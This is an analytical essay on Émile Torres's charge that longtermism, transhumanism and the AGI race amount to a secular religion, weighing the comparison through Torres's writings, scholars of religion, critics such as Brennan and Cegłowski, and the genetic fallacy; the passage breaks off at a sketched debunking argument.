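# Émile Torres's charge that longtermism and the pursuit of AGI are a secular religion

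## What does Torres say, and in which texts?

Émile P. Torres, who uses they/them pronouns, is an American philosopher and intellectual historian. Since 2021 they have argued that longtermism, transhumanism and the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) form a secular religion, one that promises a technological paradise and endangers people alive today. A secular religion is a movement that has no gods but serves some of the functions of a religion, such as offering salvation, a sacred goal and a community. Torres published their first essays on the subject as Phil Torres.

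Longtermism is the view that making the far future go better should be one of people's main moral concerns today; "strong" versions make it the overriding one. It developed within effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to look for ways to do the most good, and its best-known advocates are the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill, Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord. Transhumanism is the older view that people should be free to use technology to go far beyond present human limits of body, mind and lifespan, or that they ought to do so. A posthuman is a being so enhanced that it no longer counts as human in the ordinary sense. AGI is AI that matches people across most mental work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them.

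The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, connects all of these. In 2002 he coined the term "existential risk" for a risk that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose its long-term potential. Much of Torres's case depends on the second half of that definition, because humanity could lose its "potential" without anyone dying.

Torres grew up in a fundamentalist evangelical family that often talked about the Rapture, the sudden gathering of believers into heaven. They later became an atheist and then a transhumanist. According to Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (May 2026), Torres has acknowledged that transhumanism filled "a religion-shaped hole". For about a decade they considered themself a transhumanist, a longtermist and an effective altruist, and in 2017 they published an introduction to existential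 risks. They now call themself an "ardent apostate". This history gives Torres first-hand knowledge of the people they criticise. But it is a single case, and someone who went from one faith to what felt like another may be quick to assume that others did the same.

### The essays of 2021 and 2022

Torres's *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"*, published in *Current Affairs* in July 2021, opens with climate change. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a funder of research on existential risk, had told CNBC that climate change would not be an existential risk without a runaway scenario, in which warming feeds on itself until it is out of control. Torres explains that longtermists rank disasters by their effect on the very far future, so warming that kills great numbers of people but leaves civilisation able to recover ranks low. Torres quotes Bostrom's description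 of the worst catastrophes in history as "mere ripples". They also quote a 2013 dissertation by the longtermist Nick Beckstead, who thought it plausible that saving a life in a rich country matters substantially more than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because rich countries innovate more. In Torres's view, such reasoning excuses neglect of today's poor and could excuse atrocities if political leaders took it seriously.

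Torres spends little of this essay on the religious charge. They write that longtermism is "akin to a secular religion built around the worship of 'future value'", with its own "secularised doctrine of salvation". They take the second phrase from Thomas Moynihan, a historian at Bostrom's institute, and note that he meant it approvingly. Torres drops "akin to" in the essay's next sentence, which refers to "this religion", and later writes of a "sacred dogma" and of the altar of "our potential".

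Torres uses the comparison to help explain both longtermism's appeal to the wealthy and the movement's treatment of critics. On this account, longtermism lets the wealthy worry less about global poverty and feel that they are better people for attending to larger matters, while people who believe that the stakes are cosmic have little patience with dissent. Torres reports that three colleagues, under pressure from longtermists, withdrew from joint work after Torres self-published a short critique. Torres also cites Simon Jenkins, an early effective altruist, who reported that a critical post of his disappeared from a Facebook group within an hour and that an employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism then telephoned him. These accounts come only from the aggrieved side. Even if accurate, they show a movement that guards its reputation closely, as do many organisations with no doctrine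 of salvation.

Torres does not reject concern for future generations. Torres writes that people matter equally no matter when they live, and advises readers to care about the long term without being longtermists.

Torres made the longer philosophical argument in *Against longtermism*, published in the magazine Aeon in October 2021. Writing as a former longtermist, they call the view "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today". They also refer to a "central dogma", that nothing matters more than fulfilling humanity's potential, and to "almost religious language". The vocabulary is milder than in Current Affairs, and the argument is an ethical one that does not depend on the religious terms.

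Torres's account of longtermism starts from an analogy between a person and a species. Frank Ramsey, an exceptionally gifted Cambridge philosopher, mathematician and economist, died in 1930 at 26. Ramsey lost the rest of his life, and the world lost the work he would have done. An admirer might think the lost work was the greater tragedy. On Torres's reading, longtermists think about humanity in the same way. They believe extinction would be terrible for the people it killed, but that the loss of everything humanity could have become would be far worse.

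Torres considers the analogy flawed, and an obvious difficulty is that humanity, unlike Ramsey, is not a subject for whom things can go well or badly. But a longtermist doesn't need the analogy. Anyone who thinks that additional happy lives make the world better can add up the lives that extinction would prevent and reach the same ranking. Torres therefore has to challenge that premise too, which is one reason Torres goes on to ask in the essay what "potential" means.

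Torres finds three components in it:

- **Transhumanism.** Humanity would fall short of its potential if it stayed as it is, so fulfilling that potential includes becoming posthuman, or creating posthumans.
- **Space expansion.** Spreading beyond Earth gives access to vastly more room, matter and energy, and so to a far larger population.
- **Total utilitarianism.** This is the moral theory on which the best outcome is the one with the greatest total of wellbeing. It supplies a reason to want the other two, since a larger population of happier beings means a larger total.

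This is the most useful step in the essay. Torres shows that in Bostrom's writings, and to a fair extent in Ord's, the word "potential", which sounds unobjectionable, stands for a particular and contestable picture of the future. The objection does not apply to everyone who identifies as a longtermist. MacAskill defines longtermism in terms of positively influencing the long-term future, without mentioning posthumans or galaxies, and a person could accept that definition while hoping that humans stay much as they are.

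Torres concludes that longtermism is dangerous, because once fulfilling humanity's potential outranks everything else, severe harm to living people may be justified for its sake. Torres also concludes that longtermism is self-defeating. Fulfilling that potential takes ever more powerful technology, which longtermists themselves consider the source of most existential risk, so pursuing the goal makes its loss more likely. This second conclusion applies to longtermists who speed up the technology, but much less to those who campaign to delay it.

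Torres wrote *Understanding "longtermism"* for Salon in August 2022, when MacAskill was promoting the idea to a general audience. The religious charge is a single adjective in Torres's definition of longtermism as a "quasi-religious worldview" shaped by transhumanism and utilitarian ethics. Torres does not defend the adjective, and says they will set the dangers aside to examine the community the view emerged from. They begin with Bostrom, his transhumanism and his arrangements with Alcor, a company that freezes the dead in the hope of reviving them. The essay is largely about where longtermism came from and who holds it, which can tell readers a good deal about the movement but not whether its arguments are good.

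### From longtermism to the AI companies

In 2023 the target grew. In May, when the magazine's editor Nathan J. Robinson interviewed Torres for Current Affairs' *Why Effective Altruism and “Longtermism” Are Toxic Ideologies* (2023), effective altruism stood beside longtermism in the title. Torres was by then working with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru on a paper about the origins of the race to build AGI, and the two needed a short name for the group of ideologies that they held responsible. Torres proposed TESCREAL, and set it out for general readers in June in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. The letters stand, in rough order of appearance, for:

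| Ideology | As Torres describes it |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | The "backbone" of the bundle: re-engineering humans into posthumans |
| Extropianism | The first organised transhumanist movement, of the late 1980s and early 1990s |
| Singularitarianism | The belief that a "Singularity", when technical progress outruns human comprehension, will help to bring about utopia |
| Cosmism | A more ambitious transhumanism, with uploaded minds and the engineering of spacetime |
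| Rationalism | The community around the website LessWrong, founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, which tries to improve human reasoning |
| Effective altruism | The same methods turned to ethics |
| Longtermism | The "galaxy brain" on top, which gives the far future priority |

Torres's essay defines a "TESCREAList" in two ways. Near the start, it is someone who endorses most or all of the bundle. Later, it is anyone "linked to more than one of these ideologies", a much broader definition. Elon Musk and the OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, both on Torres's list of examples, easily meet the broader definition, but Torres would need more evidence to show that either of them endorses most of the seven ideologies.

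This essay also contains the fullest version of the religious charge. Torres writes that twentieth-century atheists found their lives lacked the meaning and hope that traditional religion had provided, so "they invented a new, secular religion" in which people build heaven for themselves. In Torres's account, AGI takes the place of God, and the bundle is "a 'religion' for atheists". In 2021 Torres had made only a hedged comparison to religion. Here Torres drops the hedges and gives a short history of how this religion arose and what need it met. Torres gives no evidence at this point that the founders of transhumanism reasoned this way.

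In an interview carried by ZNetwork, Torres reconstructs the reasoning that makes AGI so important to its proponents. If every problem is an engineering problem, then a superintelligence is a super-engineer that can "engineer paradise". Torres grants that Microsoft and Google also want profits, but calls the profit motive only part of the picture. There is some evidence that these ideas also played a part. Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind, and Altman has credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI and with a critical role in the decision to start OpenAI. This shows that the ideas influenced the founding of the companies, but not that the ideas are religious.

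Religion plays a much smaller part in "The TESCREAL bundle", which Gebru and Torres published in the journal First Monday in April 2024, than in the Truthdig essay. According to the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, engineers can evaluate a system built for a specific application by standard methods, but nobody can properly test an undefined system such as "AGI" for safety. Gebru and Torres argue that many researchers still treat building AGI as an unquestioned goal because it rests on values inherited from the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They repeat this argument on *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR. In their view, the racism, ableism and class prejudice of that movement persist among those who build AGI, and the results harm marginalised groups and centralise power. The paper does involve eschatology,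 the doctrine of last things. Jaiswal (2025), in a research summary also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*, counts utopian and apocalyptic convictions among the properties that the seven ideologies share. But the paper's main thesis concerns eugenics, and a reader could accept all of it while seeing no use in the comparison with religion.

The danger Torres describes has also changed. In 2021, Torres feared what a future leader might do for the sake of trillions of people not yet born. In the paper with Gebru, products already on the market are causing the harm.

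Torres kept writing for Truthdig, which lists at least seven of their essays from June 2023 to October 2025. One, from August 2023, is about the destruction caused by past attempts to reach utopia. *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology*, from April 2025, contributes most to the religious charge because it divides the charge into two parts. Torres calls one part a descriptive eschatology, the belief that digital beings will replace biological ones within decades, whether anybody likes it or not. The other part is normative, the belief that this replacement would be good and that people should help bring it about.

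The division matters because someone can hold the descriptive belief and dread what it predicts. For the descriptive part, Torres cites Musk, who wrote that humanity increasingly appears to be a "biological bootloader" for digital superintelligence. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control. Torres also cites Bostrom's conjecture that, unless research effectively stops, humanity will eventually obtain every important capability that some possible technology could provide. For the normative part, they cite the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who has argued that people should embrace succession to AI and prepare for it.

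Sutton's statement is plain enough, but Yudkowsky's, which Torres places beside it, is weaker evidence. Yudkowsky said he would accept the sacrifice of humanity if it were the only reliable way to create superintelligences that care about each other and have fun, but he added that people do not now face this choice. He also opposes building such systems in the near future. Torres writes that just about everyone in Silicon Valley holds the descriptive belief, and supports this with quotations from a few prominent men.

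Here Torres also argues that religious belief contributes to the danger. Torres writes that a "quasi-religious conviction that our species has an expiration date" is driving AI companies towards catastrophe, and asks readers to treat the ideology itself as an existential threat on a par with thermonuclear war. Torres first gives older examples, including American Christians whose expectation of the end times has affected policy in the Middle East. The argument does not require the prophecy to be false, because a belief about the end of the world can move powerful people to act whether or not it is true.

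By the May 2026 interview, Torres was applying the charge to people who regard each other as enemies. The month before, a man had thrown a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home in San Francisco. The suspect had feared that AI would cause human extinction, and the investor Marc Andreessen, an advocate of fast AI development, blamed the "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult". Religion News Service reports that Torres sees the quarrel between "doomers", who want AI development stopped, and "accelerationists", who want it unregulated, as a "clash of eschatologies" within a single secular religion. In Torres's view, both sides want to colonise space and build a civilisation across many galaxies, but disagree about timing.

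The rationalist writer Ozy Brennan objected in the same article that the difference goes deeper. Brennan said Andreessen expects AI to be transformative in the way the internet was, while many safety advocates expect something that could kill everyone or make them immortal. Brennan has a point about Andreessen, and it weakens the claim that the two camps share one eschatology. But Brennan conceded that the two sides' views are similar in many ways, and compared their hostility to that between different kinds of Lutherans.

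Torres's entry for the Oxford Research Encyclopedia, *TESCREAL*, which the interviewer described as forthcoming, has since appeared. In it, Torres presents AGI as integral to a "grand eschatological vision" in which posthumans spread through the accessible universe, and recommends the TESCREAL framework as a way to get at the root causes of the AGI race. The entry's summary does not use the word "religion".

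### Three claims

Torres makes three claims about the longtermist and AGI movements: that they resemble a religion, that their beliefs are therefore unreliable, and that they are dangerous. Readers, and sometimes Torres, conflate these claims.

Torres's claim that longtermism and the pursuit of AGI resemble religion varies more from text to text than their other claims do. Torres states it in passing in Current Affairs and Salon, hardly relies on it in Aeon, and makes it secondary to eugenics in First Monday. They support it with a series of parallels only in the Truthdig essay of June 2023 and the 2026 interview.

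Torres argues at length, and on several grounds, that longtermism and the pursuit of AGI are dangerous. In Current Affairs and Aeon, the danger comes from the moral weight that longtermists give to the far future. In First Monday, it comes from inherited prejudice and concentrated power. These arguments could still hold if the comparison to religion failed. In the Truthdig essay of April 2025, however, Torres treats quasi-religious conviction as part of what makes the companies pursuing AGI dangerous.

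Torres makes no comparable argument that being a religion makes longtermism unreliable. Torres does give reasons to think longtermism is mistaken, mainly in Aeon, but they concern a bad analogy and a self-defeating goal, not religion. Torres comes closest to an argument from religion in two remarks about motive. One is that longtermism is what the rich want to hear, and the other is that transhumanists invented a faith because they missed the old one. A reader may well conclude from these remarks that the beliefs are wishful thinking. Torres doesn't say so, and doesn't supply the premise this conclusion would need, that people who want something to be true have no good independent reasons for believing it.

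## How far does the comparison with religion hold?

Torres gave the most compact list of parallels in the 2026 interview with Religion News Service. Followers hope for immortality, for a paradise without suffering and for "a heaven in the literal heavens". The Singularity resembles the Rapture, an AI catastrophe resembles the Last Judgement, and cryonics, the freezing of the dead, offers a chance of resurrection. If AGI also takes the place of God, as Torres wrote in Truthdig, most of Christian eschatology has a technological counterpart. A critic could draw up a similar list for almost any ambitious movement, so it matters whether the followers have written such things themselves.

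### What believers have written

Some of the people Torres criticises draw the comparison openly. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped to popularise the term AGI, begins *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010) with ten "convictions" about the future. One is that science will achieve "most of the promises of religions". Goertzel's fellow cosmist Giulio Prisco drafted the list, and Goertzel revised it.

Cosmists also provide the clearest support for the idea of superintelligence as a god. *Transhumanist religion 2.0*, published by the Kurzweil Library, predicts that "God-like beings" will exist in the future and may be able to affect the present by engineering spacetime. The heads of AI companies use less exalted language. Altman has suggested that "we will be the first species ever to design our own descendants". Musk has warned that AI could become "an immortal dictator from which we would never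 escape", according to a Washington Post headline cited in Robert Geraci and Simon Robinson's *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (2019). A descendant or a dictator can be enormously powerful without being a god. People would also have built this god themselves, and many of them worry that it won't do what they want, which is not how worshippers usually talk. The superintelligence they describe resembles a god in power and knowledge, but seldom in moral authority.

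Popular books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil best support the comparison between the Singularity and the Rapture. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010) reads them as saying that technology is moving inexorably towards a moment soon when machine intelligence races past human intelligence and people can copy their minds into machines. Like the Rapture, this event would be sudden and near, and would free people from their bodies. But unlike the Rapture, which separates believers from everyone else, the Singularity would arrive for sceptics too. Kurzweil also bases his forecast on trends in computing, and anyone can check whether they continue. Not all believers think the event is inevitable. Prisco explains in the manifesto that "will" expresses an intention: "we want to do this, we are confident that we can do it".

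There is much better evidence for the comparison between uploading and immortality. One of the ten convictions is that uploading will give "an indefinite lifespan to those who choose to leave biology behind". In *Letter from Utopia* (Bostrom, 2008), an imaginary posthuman tells the people of today that "Your body is a deathtrap", and urges them to defeat ageing and eventually to move their minds to "more durable media". The tone resembles Christian writing about the prison of the flesh. Yet the life on offer is very long rather than eternal. The narrator calls death "the darkness that ultimately surrounds all life", and looks ahead only as far as the heat death of the universe, when no usable energy will remain.

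Bostrom's narrator recommends "liquid nitrogen as a backup", a reference to cryonics. This is a rather modest form of resurrection, since it means storing a body until medicine can repair it. Goertzel and Prisco go much further, expecting people to eventually "resurrect the dead by 'copying them to the future'". Moravec and Kurzweil have similar hopes. They believe a person is a pattern in the brain, so a sufficiently exact replica of someone who died would be that person. Resurrection by copying needs no surviving body and is closer to the Christian idea of resurrection than cryonics is.

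The same manifesto promises that "we will spread to the stars and roam the universe", and Kurzweil expects intelligence to transform the "dumb" matter of the cosmos. But Torres's phrase about the literal heavens is partly a pun, because the paradise is not really in the sky, though space would make room for more of it. Moravec and Kurzweil put it in virtual worlds, and Bostrom's narrator says that Utopia is a better kind of life rather than a location.

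The Last Judgement fits worst. An AI that killed everyone would not be sorting the good from the wicked.

### Huxley's new religion

In *Highway to Hell*, an episode of Population Balance's podcast, Torres said that transhumanism developed "explicitly as a replacement for traditional religion". This is true for one important figure, Julian Huxley, the British evolutionary biologist who became the first head of UNESCO. In a private note of February 1951, he wrote, "Why not Transhumanism for the religion of the future?" (Dunér 2025, *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism*). In a lecture later that year, he predicted that transhumanism would supersede partial truths such as Marxism, Christian theology and liberal individualism.

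Huxley's 1957 essay *Transhumanism*, which made the word known, adopts the form of a creed. He wrote that once enough people can truly say "I believe in transhumanism", humanity will be consciously fulfilling its "real destiny", and he also wrote of a "cosmic duty". But he asked for fairly earthly things: better education, less ugly towns, a policy on population growth and techniques for reaching spiritual experience. He did not mention uploaded minds or endless life, and he wanted "man remaining man". He wanted a religion, though he did not promise heaven. Most people who now promise something like heaven do not want a religion, although Kurzweil has written of the need for a new one.

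Dunér's working hypothesis is that many people later came to share Huxley's vision, but she points out that today's transhumanists seldom discuss him at length. Huxley named transhumanism in its evolutionary sense, and his note shows what he had in mind, but it is therefore much weaker evidence of why people joined the movement decades later.

Torres's worry about where such a religion might lead has a precedent. In 1942 the novelist Aldous Huxley warned his brother Julian that any religion focused on a better future risked becoming ruthless.

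### Scholars who describe and critics who condemn

The historian David Noble made a broader comparison in *The Religion of Technology* (1997), about 25 years before Torres's essays. Noble argued that Western inventors had long hoped to regain a lost perfection through technology, and he traced this hope back to medieval monks. He criticized it because he thought dreams of transcendence distracted engineers from ordinary human needs. The scholars of religion J. Barton Scott and Pamela Klassen, in The Immanent Frame's *Digital intervention*, call AI the latest chapter of Noble's history. They too are condemning, arguing that talk of a weightless "cloud" hides the mines, cooling systems and cables on which AI depends.

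Geraci (2008) provides the most careful comparison, and it is mainly descriptive. *Apocalyptic AI* identifies three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic thought: alienation in the present world, longing for a new, heavenly one, and the transformation of humans so they can live there in purified bodies. Geraci found all three in popular books on robotics. Moravec and his fellow authors feel alienated because biological minds learn slowly and die. Their new world is virtual, and they expect people to enter it by leaving their bodies behind. Geraci considers these ideas important whether or not the predictions are plausible, because they affect public debate and funding. He had no need to discredit the movement, so his work is good independent support for Torres's comparison.

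Geraci also claims that Jewish and Christian beliefs caused these ones, which is harder to establish because people who don't want to die might arrive at similar hopes without that influence. Geraci contrasts this with Japan, where Buddhist and Shinto ideas helped people to welcome robots as participants in everyday life, and Shinto priests performed ceremonies for some early industrial robots before they began work. The contrast suggests that religious background affects how a society imagines machines, though Japan differs from the United States in many other ways.

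In the symposium that Geraci and Robinson introduce, the anthropologist Beth Singler argues that anxiety is at the root of both the hope and the despair in visions of AI. Her account is also descriptive, and it gives some support to Torres's view that optimists and doomers belong together. But people also feel anxious when they have noticed a real danger.

Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain affiliated with Harvard, extends the comparison to the whole technology industry in *Tech Agnostic* (2024). In the subtitle, he calls technology the world's most powerful religion and says it needs a reformation, so he wants to reform the faith he criticizes. Gómez-Marín simply condemns transhumanism, calling it a "death cult" in *The false religion of transhumanism*. Calling transhumanism false is a stronger charge than calling it religious, and Geraci's parallels cannot support the stronger charge.

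### Two kinds of definition

Whether the movement is a religion or only resembles one depends on how religion is defined. Scholars have defined it in two main ways. Substantive definitions are based on what people believe in. The classic example is the Victorian anthropologist Edward Tylor's definition of religion as belief in spiritual beings. Functional definitions are based on what beliefs and practices do for people, such as providing what the theologian Paul Tillich called an ultimate concern, holding a community together, or offering salvation.

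The label fails on a substantive definition of religion, which requires belief in the supernatural. A superintelligence would be a machine that obeyed the laws of physics, and the people trying to build one agree that it does not exist yet. Bostrom's narrator rules out magic and wishful thinking, and says, "My existence breaks no law of nature." Cosmism is harder to classify because some of its ideas are closer to religious belief. Goertzel (2010), in *Some Cosmist Principles*, suggests that everything has a form of awareness and that the universe as a whole quite likely has one too. But a person can be a transhumanist or a longtermist without believing any of this.

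A functional definition of religion fits much better. For a strong longtermist, the far future is an ultimate concern almost by definition. There is a close community in the San Francisco Bay Area, where Brennan has regularly been to parties where half the guests think the other half are driving humanity extinct. Rationalists also have some ritual in Secular Solstice, a winter gathering with songs and speeches. Daniel Speyer has shortened Bostrom's letter into a speech for it. The movement also offers salvation from ageing, death and extinction.

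But the same definition covers Marxism, which has its sacred texts, its martyrs and a promised end to class conflict. It also covers nationalism, in which people are expected to die for their country and those who do are honored with shrines. Some forms of environmentalism fit too, with their belief in a lost harmony with nature, human guilt and a coming reckoning. Anyone who calls the pursuit of AGI a religion in this sense should be willing to say the same of all three. Many scholars are, but then the label doesn't distinguish the pursuit of AGI from these other movements, and it loses much of its force as an accusation.

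A defender of Torres could reply that the distinction between religious and secular is unreliable. The Immanent Frame article argues that the line between them is a product of history and that people in different places draw it differently. That is a fair reason not to treat the substantive test as final, and equally a reason not to present the claim that the movement is "really" a religion as a discovery.

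Another problem with Torres's description of a religion for atheists is that some transhumanists already have a religion. *Brief Comparison of Cosmism and Transfigurism* (Cannon, 2010) counts Buddhists and Mormons among them. Cannon, himself a Mormon, compared the ten cosmist convictions with his own views and expected readers to see compatibilities. Transhumanism's promises must be fairly close to religious ones for the two to be compatible, but for Cannon they evidently do not replace a lost faith.

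Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, accepts much of the comparison but doesn't see it as a criticism. Atheists do not expect a god or an afterlife to put things right, Brennan writes, so they have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933. If working together for a better world is enough to make a religion, Brennan adds, "I'm all for religion." This is a good answer to the suggestion that a secular hope is sinister. But it doesn't address how unusual this particular hope is, since most humanists do not expect to live for millions of years. The manifesto is also a less secular example than it looks, because a religious humanist wrote it, as Brennan concedes in a footnote.

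Epstein's remarks to Religion News Service in effect answer Brennan. He called the movement a religion with more influence than most others now have, and said its members are so confident that they think their view of AI "justifies almost anything". On this view, the beliefs matter because of their influence, and their resemblance to other harmless hopes doesn't excuse them. Epstein is right that influence deserves scrutiny. But influence and overconfidence can both do harm without being religious, and people can look for evidence of either without deciding what counts as a religion.

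### One movement or several?

Using the label also assumes that there is a single movement. Torres thinks safety advocates and accelerationists belong to one family, whose disputes "can be vicious" but whose members "share most everything else".

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a hard test of this claim. It gained followers in 2023, partly as a way to mock effective altruists' caution. An early e/acc website declared "no affinity for biological humans or even the human mind structure", and proponents such as Guillaume Verdon argue that failing to accelerate is the real existential threat. The acronym TESCREAL has no letter for e/acc, but Torres includes it in the bundle because they think it differs from effective altruism only on timing. Epstein similarly speaks of "sects or denominations". But timing is a large difference here, because if Yudkowsky is right, building superintelligence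 soon would kill everyone.

Brennan's main objection, that the two camps disagree about what AI will do, comes with a substantial concession. In Brennan's essay, Yudkowsky and Andreessen agree that human minds are not special, that the future will become very strange very quickly, that AI is among the technologies that matter most, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread to the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose shared belief in voting and free speech would be obvious to a medieval peasant. (The second premise is hard to square with Brennan's later remark that Andreessen expects AI to change the world only as the internet did.)

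The political analogy partly supports Torres. An outsider would learn something from hearing that both American parties believe in liberal democracy, and may also learn something from the term TESCREAL. But nobody would hold Democrats responsible for what Republicans do just because both believe in elections. Brennan objects that Torres confuses the premises of a conversation with the beliefs of everyone who takes part in it. For example, an effective altruist may fear advanced AI and have no interest in becoming posthuman.

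They also disagree about whether the shared goal is good for humanity. Torres argues that even the best outcome of the AGI race would sideline and eliminate the human species. Brennan calls Yudkowsky "one of the most profoundly anti-death people I have ever met", and objects to Torres's portrayal of him as favouring extinction. Much of this disagreement depends on a question of personal identity, whether an upload with Brennan's memories and personality would still be Brennan. If so, uploading is a way to survive, but if it would only be a copy, a world of uploads is one from which people have disappeared. Calling the hope of uploading religious does not help to answer that question.

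Torres's claim is easier to defend if it is about the influence of these ideologies rather than membership in them. As Globaia notes in its summary of the First Monday paper, many people who work on AI are unaware of their closeness to these ideologies, and Gebru and Torres's claim is about what drives the race to build AGI. Torres calls Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, "essentially an EA company", and many of its founders did have ties to effective altruism, as did its early backers. Those founders left OpenAI because they thought it was not careful enough. Anthropic's history is therefore evidence both of how far the ideas have spread and of how seriously the people who hold them can disagree.

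The philosopher Seth Lazar, of the Australian National University, doubts the history behind even this claim. He told Religion News Service that the TESCREAL concept is "highly polemical" and leaves out strands in the history of AI that do not fit it. He also blamed the lack of serious engagement with it on Gebru and Torres, who he said use social media to attack anyone who disagrees. Torres answered that the concept is fairly new and that more people are using it, that "polemical" is in the eye of the beholder, and that a movement so powerful and "often racist" is a good reason to be upset. This reply defends the tone but does not address Lazar's historical point. Torres comes closer to addressing it in the Population Balance interview, where they name capitalism and utopian ideologies as the two main forces behind the AGI race. Crediting capitalism, however, reduces how much of the race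 a secular religion can explain.

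## Does a resemblance to religion count against a belief?

Even an exact match between the pursuit of AGI and Christian eschatology would not show that the people pursuing AGI are mistaken. Judging a belief true or false by its origin, without examining the reasons for it, is the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said he hit on the ring structure of benzene while daydreaming about a snake seizing its own tail. Daydreams are a poor guide to chemistry, but chemists accept the ring structure because experiments support it.

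The novelist and Christian apologist C. S. Lewis described a similar fallacy in 1941 and called it Bulverism. A Bulverist assumes that an opponent is wrong and explains the error without first showing that it is one. Lewis named the practice after an imaginary founder, Ezekiel Bulver, who at the age of five heard his father maintain that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replied, "Oh you say that because you are a man." Lewis gave the example of a man who thinks he has plenty of money in the bank. Nobody can tell whether this is wishful thinking by studying his character. Someone has to add up the figures first, and his wishes are relevant as an explanation only if the figures show he is mistaken.

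Lewis's targets included Freudians. Freud himself, in *The Future of an Illusion* (1927), called religion an illusion because it grew out of wishes, but added that an illusion need not be false. By the same reasoning, belief in uploaded minds, like belief in the Christian heaven, could grow out of wishes and still be true.

Inferring that a belief is unreliable because it resembles a religion also requires the premise that religions are unreliable. Cannon, the Mormon transhumanist, would reject that premise. An atheist may accept it, but should then ask what makes religions unreliable. The usual complaints are that believers rely on revelation and authority and that nobody can test their claims. A belief about AI shares these defects only if people hold it in the same way. Religions have often promised to end death, but making that promise is not one of the defects.

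### "Religion 2.0"

A well-known example of the inference is *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), a talk the web developer Maciej Cegłowski gave in Zagreb. Cegłowski called belief in superintelligence "a form of religion". He said believers do not have to start with God because they imagine building something with God's powers, so "even committed atheists can rationalize their way into the comforts of faith". He added that the ideas are hard to uproot because they appeal to religious instincts. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* recommended the talk to new readers in June 2026.

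One rationalist reader accused Cegłowski of Bulverism, citing his remark that the computer that takes over the world is a staple of science fiction. The accusation is unfair to the talk as a whole. Cegłowski hinted early on at religious conversion and cults, but he raised eleven substantive objections before he argued that the belief is a religion. For instance, he said that nobody can define general intelligence well enough to know whether it can be maximised, and that AI had advanced through fairly simple networks trained on huge amounts of data, not through programs that redesign themselves. Lewis asked critics to refute first and explain afterwards, and Cegłowski largely kept to that order.

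But Cegłowski also wanted the resemblance to count on its own, even with listeners who found the case for superintelligence convincing. He asked them to imagine visitors in funny robes who say that a UFO will arrive in two years, and whose reasoning they can't fault after an hour's conversation. The listeners should believe the visitors on what Cegłowski called the inside view, which judges arguments on their merits. But the visitors are plainly a cult on the outside view, which looks at who is talking and how they live. Cegłowski supported the outside view by citing the blogger Scott Alexander. As a young man, Alexander found one crank history after another convincing, although they contradicted each other, and concluded that he couldn't trust his own sense of being convinced.

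The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded and which by then worked on the risks of superintelligence, answered Cegłowski point by point in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017). MIRI replies to the charge of religion that religion and medicine both promise to heal the sick, but only medicine can do it, and that people can tell them apart only by looking at the arguments and the results. MIRI accepts that an odd appearance is some evidence against an idea, but holds that it stops mattering much once a listener has heard the arguments, just as a builder's scruffy van matters less to a customer after a surveyor has inspected the wall.

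That is right for a listener who can inspect the arguments. Alexander couldn't, and for someone in his position the robes are still useful information, so MIRI and Cegłowski were to some extent advising different people. MIRI also objects that anyone taking the outside view would have dismissed Norman Borlaug, the plant breeder, if he had predicted that he would save a billion lives. They would have, but they would also have dismissed everyone who made the same prediction and saved nobody, and MIRI doesn't say how many such people there might be.

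Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, goes further than Cegłowski, with less support. Thelot describes a six-stage pattern in stories about the end of the world: a corrupt present, a prophecy, a time of trials, a moment when humanity might perish, a rescue and a utopia. The story told about AI has a counterpart for each stage, with mass unemployment as the trials and the engineer who makes the machine safe as the rescuer. From these similarities, Thelot infers that policymakers should give warnings about AI less weight, and that the warnings are interesting mainly for the old, buried fears behind them.

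Thelot draws this conclusion without examining whether the warnings are correct, so the charge of Bulverism is fair here. The pattern is also loose enough to fit events that nobody doubts. A patient is ill, a doctor warns her of worse to come, she goes through painful treatment, she nearly dies on the operating table, a surgeon saves her, and she recovers. Thelot also writes that people may be getting closer to realising the AI scenarios, which, if so, is a reason to keep the warnings on the policy agenda. The essay's closing question, who would share in any technological paradise, is a better one and does not depend on the comparison with the Book of Revelation. Thelot points out that facial recognition already misidentifies Black and brown faces.

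Torres doesn't make this inference. Cegłowski and Thelot use the resemblance to decide how far to believe the warnings, while Torres is concerned with what believers will do. Torres thinks people who are sure that trillions of future lives are at stake may accept terrible harm to the living. Torres can support this prediction with evidence about conduct without committing the genetic fallacy. But fully judging how dangerous it is to act on a belief about superintelligence also requires asking how likely the belief is to be true. A mayor who evacuates a town because she expects a flood saves lives if her forecast is sound, but does harm if it is baseless.

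### When origins do matter

Sometimes the source of a belief is a good reason to give it up. A traveller reads ten to four on a station clock and then learns that the clock stopped last week. It may really be ten to four, but she no longer has any reason to think so, because the clock would have shown that time at any hour of the day. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning a debunking argument. A debunking argument against the hope of a technological paradise would go like this:

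1. People believe that AGI will bring paradise because they want a substitute for heaven.
2. That wish would have led them to the belief whether or not it was true.
3. They have no good independent reason for the belief.
4. Therefore they are not justified in holding it.

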